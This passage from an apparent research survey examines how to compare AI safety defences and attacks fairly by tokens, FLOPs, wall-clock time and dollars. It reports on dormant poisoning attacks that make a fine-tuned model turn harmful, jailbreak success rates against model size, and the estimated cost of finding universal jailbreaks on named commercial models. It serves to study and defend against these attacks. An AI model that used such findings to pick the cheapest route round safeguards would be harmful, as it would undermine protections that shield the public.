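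The reversal is therefore most relevant to guard models that write out their reasoning. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that one such guard writes about 238 tokens per verdict and takes about 10 seconds, while a guard that only outputs a label takes 68 milliseconds, though both count as one call. The faster guard was also more accurate at judging responses, but did worse on images. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) similarly found that a small classifier that reads the text once performed about as well as a much larger reasoning guard. The paper attributes this to moderation being a bounded labelling decision, unlike the multi-step problems on which written reasoning is known to help. It adds that current benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning.

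Majority voting is harder to apply to safety methods because it requires answers that a program can recognise as the same. It works when the output is a verdict, such as safe or unsafe, but *Saffron-1* notes that replies to harmful requests have no fixed answer to vote on. For free text, the fairer baseline is to generate more replies and pick among them with a small classifier.

### Eight draws or nineteen

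Researchers who match on tokens still have to decide which tokens count. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) faced this choice in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, which compares a verification system with majority voting. The system rewrites a model's answer as a series of small steps, has other models judge each step, and then either certifies the answer or declines to give one. Voting can also decline, by answering only when enough of the sampled answers (draws) agree.

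The verifier reads a lot of text for every token it writes, because each judge needs the problem and the argument so far. A model solving the problem reads only the question. The number of draws that voting gets for the same budget therefore depends heavily on how the comparison treats input:

| Unit of matching | Verifier, per problem | One draw | Draws for the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 44,761 | 5,284 | 8.5 |
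| Output priced at five times input | 295,433 | 27,215 | 10.9 |
| All tokens | 116,389 | 6,079 | 19.1 |

The middle row counts each output token as five input tokens, so the verifier's total is 5 × 44,761 + 71,628 and the total for one draw is 5 × 5,284 + 795. That ratio is an assumption, though it matches the price ratio used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the calculation of classifier overhead. If every model were the same size, a FLOP count would come close to the last row. But the verifier mixes models, so Gupta and colleagues call tokens only a proxy for the budget.

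The main comparison matches on output tokens and gives voting eight draws. On 100 science questions, all eight draws agreed 35 times, and the agreed answer was right 29 times (82.9%). The verifier also certified 35% of its attempts over three runs, and 87.6% of those were right. The verifier's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval for the difference from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment doesn't establish which method is more accurate.

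The paper's supplement gives results for 19 and 30 draws. Some draws produced no usable answer, so the researchers scored the vote twice, once counting these draws as disagreement and once ignoring them. The table shows voting at its strictest setting in each case, where it answers the fewest questions.

| Draws | Failed draws count as disagreement: answered / correct | Failed draws ignored: answered / correct |
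|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35% / 82.9% | 57% / 82.5% |
| 19 | 28% / 82.1% | 47% / 85.1% |
| 30 | 21% / 90.5% | 41% / 92.7% |

No setting for 19 draws answers exactly 35% of the questions, so matching on all tokens gives no result that can be compared directly with the 82.9%. The nearest results are 82.1% correct on 28 questions and 85.1% correct on 47, which give no sign that the extra draws change the conclusion. With failed draws ignored, 19 draws produced 40 right answers and 7 wrong ones, while the verifier averaged about 31 right and 4 wrong per 100 attempts. Someone who wants more answers would prefer voting here, but might prefer the verifier if a wrong answer would do serious harm.

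At 30 draws, voting answered more questions than the verifier and got more of them right, but it used 1.57 times as many total tokens and about 3.5 times as many output tokens. With eight draws, ignoring the failed draws raised the share of questions answered from 35% to 57%, with almost no loss of accuracy and no extra compute.

Software failures may also have used up part of the verifier's budget. Execution errors ended 112 of its 300 attempts, mostly because an agent got stuck in a loop. A more reliable version could certify more answers per token.

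### Revising an answer or drawing another

Some methods have the model criticise and rewrite its own answer. They tend to compare well with a single answer, but they also generate several times as much text. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested seven reasoning methods against majority voting on two sets of maths problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

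Mirzaei counted the tokens each method generated, including critiques and discarded drafts, and compared the method's accuracy with that of voting at the same number of tokens. To save compute, he generated 16 answers per question once and drew smaller groups from them to estimate the accuracy of voting at each budget. When a method's token count fell between those of two group sizes, he interpolated.

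Across 36 comparisons, no method was significantly better than voting, and in ten the method was significantly worse. Only two of those ten differences remain significant after correcting for all 36 tests. Still, the three methods that use tokens to judge or rewrite the model's own work did worse than voting in all 18 of their comparisons.

On the harder problems, the 7-billion-parameter model got 66.7% right with a single answer of about 540 tokens. With Self-Refine, which adds three rounds of criticism and revision, it used 2,627 tokens and still got 66.7%. Voting with the same number of tokens as Self-Refine got 73.0%.

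Matching on calls would have given voting a further advantage. Self-Refine makes seven calls to the model, but a critique or revision is shorter on average than a fresh solution. Seven independent solutions would take about 3,750 tokens, 43% more than Self-Refine used.

One comparison holds the samples fixed. In Best-of-N with self-checking, the model writes eight answers and then picks the one it thinks is best. Mirzaei took the same eight answers and chose the most common one instead. Voting was better by 5 to 17 percentage points in the two smaller models. In the 7-billion-parameter model it led by only 1 to 2 points, which could be chance. The larger model agreed with the majority more often, but on the few questions where it disagreed, it was still usually wrong.

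Counting all tokens instead of only output tokens changed the size of these gaps but not their direction. Best-of-N reads 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it writes, because the model has to reread all eight answers to pick one, while voting reads 0.22 to 0.37. When Mirzaei matched on total tokens, Best-of-N's deficit grew from 7.7 to 9.1 points in one test and from 14.1 to 16.8 in another. This makes the finding more reliable than one that holds only for output tokens.

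In Reflexion, the model tries again only if it labels its first answer as wrong. The smallest model labelled all its answers as right, so it answered only once each time, and Reflexion looked like a good method for its token count. Any defence that uses more compute only in some cases, such as one that asks the model to reconsider suspicious replies, could fail in the same way, so researchers should report how often the extra step runs.

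It is unclear how much of this applies to safety. A maths answer is either right or wrong, while a critique might improve a harmful reply in many small ways. Mirzaei also points out that majority voting can't be used on open-ended tasks, so self-criticism would be compared with a weaker baseline. But the closest safety evidence is also discouraging. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tested defences that intervene in a model's reasoning before it answers. These defences either had little effect or lowered attack success by making the model refuse more harmless requests.

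### Tokens from different models

Most of the comparisons so far have used one model to generate most of the text. When the models differ, the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of compute, mainly because larger models use more FLOPs per token.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) handles this by adding up the parameters of every model that processes the text:

FLOPs = 2 × (generated tokens + prompt tokens) × (sum of the models' parameters)

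One paper includes a setup in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters writes text and two verifiers with 7 billion each score it. The verifiers share all but their last four layers, so the paper counts them as 8 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, for a total of 9.5 billion. A count of generated tokens would leave out the verifiers, which account for 84% of that total. But the 9.5 billion figure assumes that the software runs the shared layers only once. The researchers' software ran the verifiers separately, which brings the total to 15.5 billion, 63% more.

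Models also divide text into tokens differently. Zhang and colleagues found that the same user queries averaged 37 tokens for Gemma-2-9B and 67 for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of that gap probably comes from the standard text that each model's chat format adds to a prompt, and that added text matters less when the prompt or answer is longer. But if one model needs 600 tokens for an answer that another writes in 500, a limit of 3,000 tokens allows the first model five such answers and the second six.

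Tokens can differ in time and energy even after adjusting for model size. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, uses about 2.4 billion parameters per token, less than a third as many as Llama-3.1-8B. Dividing Zhang and colleagues' totals by the number of output tokens gives 55 milliseconds and 4.8 joules per token for DeepSeek, and 25 milliseconds and 6.0 joules for Llama. So a DeepSeek token takes about 70% fewer FLOPs and 20% less energy, but more than twice as long. The extra time may be due more to the software than to the model.

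Compressing a model can also change the time per token. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two reasoning models for safety and then stored each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16. At equal reasoning lengths, the compressed versions scored 3 to 7% lower on safety. But they generated 45 to 50% more tokens per second, and Balaji and colleagues argue that the extra reasoning this speed allows can make up for the loss in safety.

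The example for the compressed model doesn't quite show equal safety in equal time. The compressed model came within 1.4 percentage points of the original when it reasoned for 2,048 tokens and the original for 1,024. It took 19.1 seconds and the original took 14.9, so it had 28% more time. With only 60 test prompts, the 1.4-point gap is smaller than the effect of a single answer. The results are compatible with equal safety in equal time, but a proper test would give both models the same number of seconds.

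A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens that the user never sees, so a sample from it may take far more compute than one from a non-reasoning model of the same size. Researchers should count these hidden tokens using the provider's usage records or the serving software.

Some newer guard models reason by repeatedly updating their internal activations instead of writing text. Each update normally takes a forward pass, as a written token does. *RealGuard* (2026), which presents such a guard, includes these updates in its count of reasoning tokens and reports output tokens separately. Counting only output tokens would make a guard that ran many hidden steps appear to use as little compute as one that answered immediately.

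## Matching on wall-clock time or dollars

Seconds and dollars directly measure the longer waits for users and higher bills that a deployer notices after adding a defence. However, measured time depends on the machine and the code, and price depends on the seller.

### Four measurements called time

Papers use "time" for at least four quantities: latency, throughput, GPU-hours and elapsed training time. The *Deep Ignorance* run took 15,632 GPU-hours but only about five days, because 128 GPUs shared the work. If 256 GPUs had shared it with no loss of efficiency, the run would have taken about two and a half days and the same number of GPU-hours.

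Latency and GPU time can come apart in the same way. Suppose a busy GPU writes for 64 conversations at once and takes 20 milliseconds to add a token to each. An answer of 500 tokens then takes 10 seconds. One defence has the model write eight answers and returns the safest. Leaving out the choice among the answers, the three measures that apply to deployment are:

| | One answer | Eight in parallel | Eight in sequence |
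|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | 10 s | 10 s | 80 s |
| GPU time per request | 0.16 s | 1.25 s | 1.25 s |
| Requests per second on one GPU | 6.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The parallel version of the defence would add only a little latency, because the user waits for the longest of the eight answers. Matching on latency therefore misses most of the added compute, since the provider needs eight times as many GPUs to serve the same users. The sequential version does the same work but takes eight times as long. If SmoothLLM's sixfold latency came from running copies sequentially, better serving code could remove most of the delay, but the provider would still have to do the same amount of computation.

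### What else a timing measures

At small batch sizes, a timing may hardly depend on the model. Fernandez and colleagues timed BERT, an older language model, and found that latency stayed constant as they increased the batch size or text length, up to a point. The GPU was finishing each operation before the software had sent the next one, so they were mostly timing the software. In this range, doubling the width of the layers didn't increase latency, and halving the numerical precision didn't reduce it. Adding layers did make the model slower, because each layer needs its own instructions.

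A small safety classifier that checks one message at a time may well be in this range. If so, its latency in a research test is a poor guide to the GPU time it would use on a busy server.

The choice of software can matter even more when a method generates text. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared vLLM, a program built for generating text, with Hugging Face Transformers, a library they describe as the standard for training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, vLLM was 12 times as fast. Two teams could therefore report times for the same sampling defence that differ by an order of magnitude.

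A fair timing uses the same type and number of GPUs for both methods, with the same software, numerical precision, batch size and text lengths. It should cover the same operations in each method and exclude the first few passes, which are slow while the machine loads weights and data. Fernandez and colleagues ran 10 warm-up passes and then averaged the next 100. For a deployed defence, the number of simultaneous users should also be the same.

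Engineering effort is the hardest thing to equalise. Researchers often tune their own method's code but run the baseline as they find it, and the earlier timings of LAT and CAT came from separate codebases. Reporting FLOPs alongside seconds helps readers see whether the slower method does more computation or only runs less efficiently. Comparisons matched on training time can also be gamed, since a short time limit favours a method that improves quickly and then stalls.

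### Seconds against gigabytes

*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) meets most of these conditions. It studies an attack in which someone alters an open model so that it behaves safely at release but turns harmful once a user fine-tunes it on harmless data. The researchers fine-tuned one such model, with 3 billion parameters, under five defences on the same type of GPU. With no defence, 92.5% of harmful requests succeeded after fine-tuning.

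| Defence | Seconds per step | Peak memory (GB) | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | 2.71 | 29.4 | 1.5% | 21.2% |
| SafeDelta | 2.73 | 23.7 | 4.0% | 14.8% |
| AsFT | 2.87 | 34.0 | 87.0% | 12.8% |
| Safety-mix | 2.98 | 23.7 | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Lookahead | 3.16 | 32.6 | 1.0% | 7.6% |

Lookahead, the paper's own method, takes 10% longer per step than AsFT but needs 4% less memory, so which one ranks better depends on whether we compare time or memory. This matters little in practice because AsFT barely stops the attack.

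Lisa and Safety-mix are a better pair to compare because their attack success rates differ by only two of the 200 test prompts. Lisa, which alternates between training on safe answers and on the user's task, is 9% faster. Safety-mix, which adds safe answers to the user's data, needs 19% less memory. On a GPU with 24 GB, Safety-mix would barely fit and Lisa wouldn't. But Safety-mix refuses more than half of the harmless prompts, so most users with enough memory would prefer Lisa.

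Lookahead is slow because it previews each update before making it. It tests the previewed model on stored requests and adds a penalty only if the update would weaken the model's safe behaviour or make it refuse more harmless requests. Holding the previewed model takes extra memory. The speed depends heavily on a shortcut that uses only the sign of each gradient to estimate where the update will lead. Reconstructing the exact update took 260 times as much computation as this estimate and gave weaker protection in all three settings that Lee and colleagues tried. If they had tested only the exact version, a comparison by running time would have made lookahead look hopeless.

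The differences in time are small in absolute terms. Over the 2,000 steps of the fine-tuning run, Lookahead takes about 105 minutes and Lisa about 90. The extra 15 minutes seems worthwhile for cutting refusals of harmless prompts from 21% to 8%. Seconds per step is also a less suitable measure for some methods, such as SafeDelta, which corrects the weights after fine-tuning. The work of a single correction doesn't grow with the number of steps.

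### Overlapping generation and training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to make chat models helpful and harmless. The model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Generating answers and training on them normally alternate, so if each stage has its own GPUs, one group is idle while the other works.

Noukhovitch and colleagues ran generation and training at the same time, with some GPUs training on one batch of answers while another generated the next. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with eight H100 GPUs, one for generation and seven for training. The first four rows below come from their timings, and the last two are calculated from those.

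| | Taking turns | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| Generation per step | 21 s | 26 s |
| Training per step | 33 s | 39 s |
| Elapsed time per step | 54 s | 39 s |
| Elapsed time for 233 steps | 209 min | 151 min |
| GPU time occupied per step | 432 s | 312 s |
| GPU time spent working per step | 252 s | 299 s |

Overlapping generation and training made generation 24% slower and training 18% slower. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest this is because the two processes block each other in Python and the training GPUs have to keep sending new weights to the generating one. The whole run still took 28% less time because the GPUs were rarely idle.

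Which version uses less compute depends on the unit. Overlapping takes 28% fewer GPU-hours, but 19% more if we count only the time when the GPUs are working. Both runs used 100,000 episodes, so they are equal in samples, and their FLOPs should be nearly equal too. The final models did equally well on the paper's main test, where GPT-4o preferred each model's answers to human-written ones 57.2% of the time.

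The size of the saving is less certain. Overlapping cut the total time by almost the same proportion in two experiments, from 230 minutes to 142 (38%) in the paper's main results and from 218 to 129 (41%) on school maths problems. The abstract lists these as about 40% and 70% faster, but the first figure is a reduction in time and the second is an increase in speed. Noukhovitch and colleagues take the larger figure as a sign that overlapping may suit reasoning even better, though most of the gap comes from this change of measure.

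In a third experiment, on summarising Reddit posts, the reported gain was 25% for a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The version that took turns generated its answers with the slow training library, while the overlapping version used vLLM, so the gain combines the benefits of overlapping and better software. The chatbot experiment is a fairer comparison because both versions used vLLM.

Overlapping also makes learning less effective, because the model trains on answers that an earlier version of itself wrote. To measure this effect, Noukhovitch and colleagues had the model write enough answers for N updates before making any of those updates, with N from 1 to 64. With PPO, a common training algorithm, quality fell as N rose, although N = 2 was about as good as N = 1. Online DPO, another algorithm, was much more robust to old answers, and larger models were more robust than small ones.

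At the speeds in the table, an overlapping run can take 38% more steps before it loses its lead in wall-clock time. If it needed 20% more steps because of stale answers, it would still finish first, but it would look worse when measured by steps, tokens or FLOPs.

Models with equal scores can also differ in other ways. In the summarising experiment, the generating GPU was idle half the time, so the researchers had it write four answers per prompt instead of two and trained only on the best and the worst. The model reached the same quality in half as many steps, and trained 2.5 times as fast as the version that alternated between generating and training. It also drifted further from the original model, which the researchers treat as a sign that it may have lost some of its earlier abilities.

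More recent work tries to reduce staleness while keeping the time savings. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) traces part of the staleness to finished answers that wait in a queue before training. Its method discards surplus answers so that the rest are fresher. On six GPUs, this improved training and kept most of the time savings. Matching on time favors this method, because a count of generated tokens would include the discarded answers.

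### The case for dollars

Matching on dollars compares methods by what a deployer pays. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, argue that a narrow focus on accuracy had made AI agents needlessly complex and costly, and had misled researchers about where the gains in accuracy came from. They propose optimising accuracy and cost together. For people choosing a system to use, they recommend measuring cost in dollars rather than through stand-ins such as the number of parameters. A scientist who wants to know whether an idea works has less reason to care about current prices.

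A safety team with a fixed budget may likewise have to choose between renting more GPUs and hiring more people to attack the model, and it can't compare those options in FLOPs. Anthropic paid out $95,000 for red-teaming its first classifiers. At the assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 31,700 GPU-hours, roughly twice what *Deep Ignorance* needed for one pretraining run.

The price of labour is also uncertain. Those payouts come to only about $20 an hour over an estimated 4,720 hours. A company that hired professionals at $100 an hour would pay $472,000 for the same amount of testing.

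### Prices change, and for many reasons

The case against dollars is that a price reflects not only the resources used but also the seller's profit margin and any discount or subsidy. For example, the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers is a ratio of list prices. Suppose Anthropic sold the small classifier model at twice its running cost and the large model it guards at four times its running cost. The overhead in running costs would then be about 47%.

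Prices also move quickly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, compared the prices of reasoning models and ordinary models over four quarters:

| Quarter | Reasoning, per million tokens | Ordinary, per million tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, third | $15.00 | $0.18 | 83.3 |
| 2024, fourth | $15.00 | $0.80 | 18.8 |
| 2025, first | $0.55 | $1.07 | 0.51 |
| 2025, second | $10.00 | $0.43 | 23.4 |

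The ratio of reasoning-model prices to ordinary-model prices fell from 83 to 18.8 and then to 0.51 within two quarters, before rising again. No single model's price moved like this; the ratio depends on which models are compared. The first fall came entirely from a higher price figure for ordinary models. The second came from DeepSeek-R1, which entered the market at $0.55 when OpenAI's o1 cost $15.

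Du concludes that the premium reflects market power rather than the cost of reasoning, because no firm could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. This is suggestive, but DeepSeek may have sold at a loss to win customers, and the two models may have very different running costs. A price per token also leaves out the main expense of reasoning, the many more tokens the model writes.

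Even so, swings of this size can easily reverse a comparison. Suppose one defence has a reasoning model read each conversation once, and another has an ordinary model read it eight times with different instructions. Counting only the cost of the text they read, the reasoning model is cheaper whenever the price ratio is below 8. At Du's prices, with no change to either defence, the ordinary model would have been cheaper at the end of 2024, the reasoning model in early 2025, and the ordinary model again a few months later.

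Slower price trends also affect comparisons in dollars. Du estimates that the price of cheap models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, although individual prices scatter widely around both trends. The most expensive models follow no clear trend. A defence built on a cheap classifier would therefore tend to become cheaper relative to one that calls a top model.

A company that owns its hardware has to work out its own price per token. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) puts the cost of buying and running a server with eight B300 GPUs at $1.013 million over five years, or $0.00633 per second, which is about $2.85 per GPU-hour. It then divides the cost per second by the measured speed in tokens per second. At 10,000 tokens per second, a million tokens would cost $0.63. At 2,000 tokens per second, perhaps because few users are online, they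 would cost $3.17. For methods that run on the same server, dollars calculated this way are GPU time multiplied by a constant, so they rank the methods in the same order as GPU-hours.

### Hidden tokens and effort settings

List prices also mislead when models reason before they answer. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine tasks. In 21.8% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total, in one case 28 times as much. A revised version found this in about a third of 336 comparisons. On tasks with a single exchange, it attributed the reversals to differences in how many reasoning tokens the models used.

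*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) gives an example of how many of these tokens can be hidden from the user. In a preliminary test, Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort used about 10 billed output tokens on each of two problems from a 2025 maths competition, perhaps because it had seen them in training. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 competition. The visible reply was still a short final answer, so a count of visible text would have missed almost all of the tokens.

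Moon's main experiment tests the effort setting, which influences how much a model reasons. Sonnet 5 answered 30 competition problems five times each with effort set to high and five times with the setting left out. The prompt, token limit and prices were the same in both cases. Two other models answered each problem once for reference. The totals include wrong answers and failed attempts, because the user pays for those too.

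| Model and setting | Correct answers | Mean cost per call | Median cost per call | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, not set | 28 of 30 | 2.3¢ | 1.8¢ | 2.5¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 5, not set | 137 of 150 | 7.0¢ | 4.1¢ | 7.7¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 5, set to high | 139 of 150 | 8.0¢ | 4.2¢ | 8.7¢ |
| Claude Fable 5, not set | 30 of 30 | 21.6¢ | 10.5¢ | 21.6¢ |

Setting effort to high raised Sonnet's mean cost by 1.0 cent per call, or 15% (95% interval 0.2 to 2.0 cents). Accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points (interval −2.7 to 4.7), so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra spending improved accuracy.

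The result is odd because Sonnet's documented default is already high, so the two settings should have done the same thing. The default may differ slightly from its description, but the gap could also be due to chance. The median costs are almost identical, so most of the difference comes from a few very expensive calls, costing up to 59 cents. Moon also warns that intervals from only 30 problems may be unreliable.

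The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what higher effort costs. A side test is more informative, though it had only five problems. GPT-5.4-mini cost 1.0 cent per call at low effort and 4.1 cents at high effort, and got four problems right both times. Wani and colleagues also found sharply diminishing returns. On 198 hard science questions, raising GPT-5.5 from its high setting to the next one up added 0.3 percentage points of accuracy and, judging by their efficiency score, took about 1.7 times as many tokens.

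Models also differ in the effort level they use when none is set. GPT-5.6 defaults to medium effort, while Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 default to high. A paper that compares two guard models "at default settings" could be comparing medium effort with high, and should state the setting of each.

### Token counts with dated prices

The remedy for changing prices is to publish the token counts and the date of the price list, so that anyone can recalculate the cost. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) uses the simplest formula, with prices per million tokens:

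cost = input price × input tokens / 10⁶ + output price × output tokens / 10⁶

The output token count should include hidden reasoning. Providers charge less for cached input, and sometimes more for storing it, so a careful calculation needs separate counts of the tokens read from the cache and the tokens stored in it.

*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on an archive of scanned financial records, publishes all of these counts. The averages per attempt for two of its agents are below, with the list price per million tokens.

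| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 3,000 tokens at $4 | 4,100 tokens at $2 |
| Input read from cache | 2.31 million at $0.20 | 2.69 million at $0.10 |
| Input written to cache | 0.15 million at $5 | 0.11 million at $2.50 |
| Output, including reasoning | 16,100 tokens at $20 | 6,000 tokens at $10 |
| Recalculated cost | $1.55 | $0.61 |
| Published cost | $1.56 | $0.62 |
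| Total time, all attempts | 24.9 hours | 44.4 hours |

The recalculated costs match the published ones to within a cent. Opus took 44% less time than Sol but cost 2.5 times as much, so time and dollars rank the two agents in opposite orders. Anthropic would have to cut all of its prices by about 60% to make Opus as cheap as Sol.

Without separate counts for cached text, everything the agents read would be charged at the full input price. Opus would then cost $10.17 per attempt and Sol $5.67, which is between six and ten times too much. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* charges the full price for all input because its researchers weren't sure how the providers' caching worked. This is reasonable for estimating a budget but works poorly for comparing a defence that reuses a long fixed prompt with one that doesn't.

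Other recent benchmarks also make their prices easy to replace. *BIABench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse microscope images and similar data, always reports token counts, since prices depend on the vendor and service tier. It prices the judge model separately from the agents. *ShellBench* (2026) dates each price list and warns that its figures are not invoiced costs, because they leave out grading, infrastructure and any retries missing from the logs. It had to price Muse Wonder Full at the rates for Muse Wonder 1.0, but it records the substitution, so a reader who finds the right rates can correct the figure.

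## When the budget belongs to an attacker

In a robustness test, both the attacker and the defence have a budget, and an attack success rate means little unless the reader knows the size of the attacker's. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared several types of jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B. Within five calls to the model, a search guided by an attacker model succeeded on 60.5% of harmful requests, and random variation of the prompt succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, random variation did better, with 96.0% against 91.5% for the guided search.

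The unit used to measure the attacker's budget matters too, because ten queries to a large model take much more compute than ten to a small one.

### Ten queries, counted in FLOPs

Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked ten models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, with up to ten queries per harmful request and ten random seeds. A template attack uses ready-made prompts, a refinement attack has a second model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and a gradient attack uses the target model's weights to guide its search. They plotted success rates against FLOPs instead of queries.

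Their main measure is the compute needed to reach 50% success. Let R(q) be the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded within q queries, and C(q) the average FLOPs per request up to that point. The measure is

C(q*), where q* is the smallest q with R(q) ≥ 50%

An attack stops at its first success, so requests that succeed early add little to the average. If the attack never reaches 50% within ten queries, the measure is infinite. These are the results for two models on the HarmBench set of 200 requests:

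| Model | Attack | Success within ten queries | Compute to 50% success (trillions of FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Template | 99% | 8.2 |
| | Refinement | 99% | 15.5 |
| | Gradient | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Template | 94% | 22.8 |
| | Refinement | 97% | 38.9 |
| | Gradient | 73% | 399.7 |

The template attack succeeds within ten queries almost equally often on both models, but attacking the larger model takes 2.8 times as much compute.

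Part of this difference arises because the larger model uses more compute per answer. The models' answers averaged 180 to 320 tokens. At 250 tokens, an answer takes 0.25 trillion FLOPs from the smaller model and 3.5 trillion from the larger one, or 14 times as many. The larger model would therefore look more robust when the attacker's budget is measured in FLOPs, even if attacks on both models succeeded after the same number of queries.

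The gap is only 2.8-fold, probably because a judge model with 8 billion parameters checks every answer. According to the paper, the judge processes 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, which would take 29 to 35 trillion FLOPs per call. One such call would exceed the total in ten of the 24 cases where an attack reached 50% on HarmBench. But the totals must include some judge calls, since ten answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter model take at most 3.2 trillion FLOPs, far less than its total of 8.2 trillion. The judge calls they include were therefore probably on a shorter text than the paper states. In one case, the total for a model with 8 billion parameters was 9.2 trillion FLOPs. At least 2.9 trillion of that went to an answer, which leaves at most about 6 trillion for a judge call.

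Suppose a judge call takes 5 trillion FLOPs. The published totals then imply roughly these figures for the template attack:

| What the count includes | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| FLOPs of target and judge (trillions) | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| FLOPs of target alone (trillions) | 0.4 | 9.4 | 24 |

The judge uses the same compute whichever model is under attack, so including it hides most of the difference in size between the target models. Whether it belongs in the attacker's budget depends on the attack. The refinement attack passes the judge's verdict to its attacker model, so the judge is part of that attack. Someone using templates could read the answers themselves and wouldn't need a judge.

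Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model gives strong protection against gradient attacks, where the compute rises 20-fold, and little against template attacks, where it rises 2.8-fold. The success rates support this, since only the gradient attack does much worse on the larger model. But the gap between the two increases mostly reflects compute per query. By the same estimates, the number of queries needed to reach 50% success roughly doubles for both attacks. Each query in the gradient attack takes about ten times as many FLOPs on the larger model, because it runs 128 candidate prompts through the target and the judge adds little compute.

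Papers also define "query" differently. Ehghaghi and colleagues count a whole step of the gradient attack, with its 128 candidates, as one query. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing attacks, counts each forward pass as a query, so the same step would count as more than 100.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the unit seems to change which attack looks stronger. The refinement attack succeeds slightly more often within ten queries, but the template attack reaches 50% success with 41% fewer FLOPs. One reason is that each refinement also runs an attacker model with 7 billion parameters, which a count of queries to the target leaves out. But the two results also come from different points on the success curve, the first from its end and the second from its middle. The template attack may also reach 50% in fewer queries, in which case the ranking would change even if the unit stayed the same. Comparing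 the attacks on both queries to 50% and FLOPs to 50% would isolate the effect of the unit.

The ranking of models can change in the same way. Within ten queries, the gradient attack succeeded on 67% of requests to Qwen3-4B-SafeRL and 73% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B, so the smaller model looks more robust. But reaching a 50% success rate took 189 trillion FLOPs on the smaller model and 400 trillion on the larger one, and most of that gap is again due to model size.

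### Attackers who use a commercial service

FLOPs are a poor unit for an attack on a closed model. The attacker doesn't pay for them directly and usually can't calculate them, because the provider doesn't publish the model's size. This is why He, Wen and colleagues count calls to the target instead. Every attack requires them, anyone can count them, and providers restrict them. Repeated harmful requests can trigger rate limits, warnings or a ban, so two attacks with equal FLOPs may carry very different risks of getting caught.

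Counting only calls to the target model misses some of the compute an attacker uses. In a test on five models with at most 20 target calls per request, the search guided by an attacker model made about 50 calls to that model on average, while random variation made none. He, Wen and colleagues therefore report attacker calls separately. They acknowledge that target calls don't capture token use, prices or the labour of writing templates by hand. Calls can also differ greatly in length, since they allowed reasoning models 3,072 tokens per answer and other models 1,024.

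For someone who pays per token, dollars are the natural unit. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimate the price of finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on at least 75% of harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The estimate is roughly

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

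with a correction for candidates that are near-copies of each other. By random search, it came to about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost in each field above $14,200. That bound is the same for both models, so it can't rank them against each other.

These figures depend on how carefully the attacker spends. An attacker who drops unpromising candidates after a short test would pay about $102 to find a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5, while one who tests every candidate in full would pay $719. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, testing every candidate in full raises the cost from $307 to about $3,300 and moves chemical weapons from the cheapest of the four fields with a successful jailbreak to the second most expensive. Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini either way.

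The estimate also depends on the provider's prices. If a provider halved its price per token, its model would look half as secure with the same safeguards. The estimate leaves out skilled labour too. When an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations, 385 of 500 were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of 1,000 random ones. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for professional testers, one hour of that person's time would cost more than the $58 search. Timm and colleagues also assume that the attacker already has their software, so they regard the dollar figures as a relative measure rather than a price that any attacker would pay.

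### Attackers who run the model themselves

An attacker with open weights pays for hardware instead. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that attacking one model with all 200 requests took 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour for template or refinement attacks and 3 to 10 GPU-hours for gradient attacks, depending on the model's size. The gradient attack's GPU-hours vary only about threefold, although its FLOPs per query differ about tenfold between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models. Counting FLOPs therefore probably exaggerates how much a larger model slows down someone who rents GPUs.

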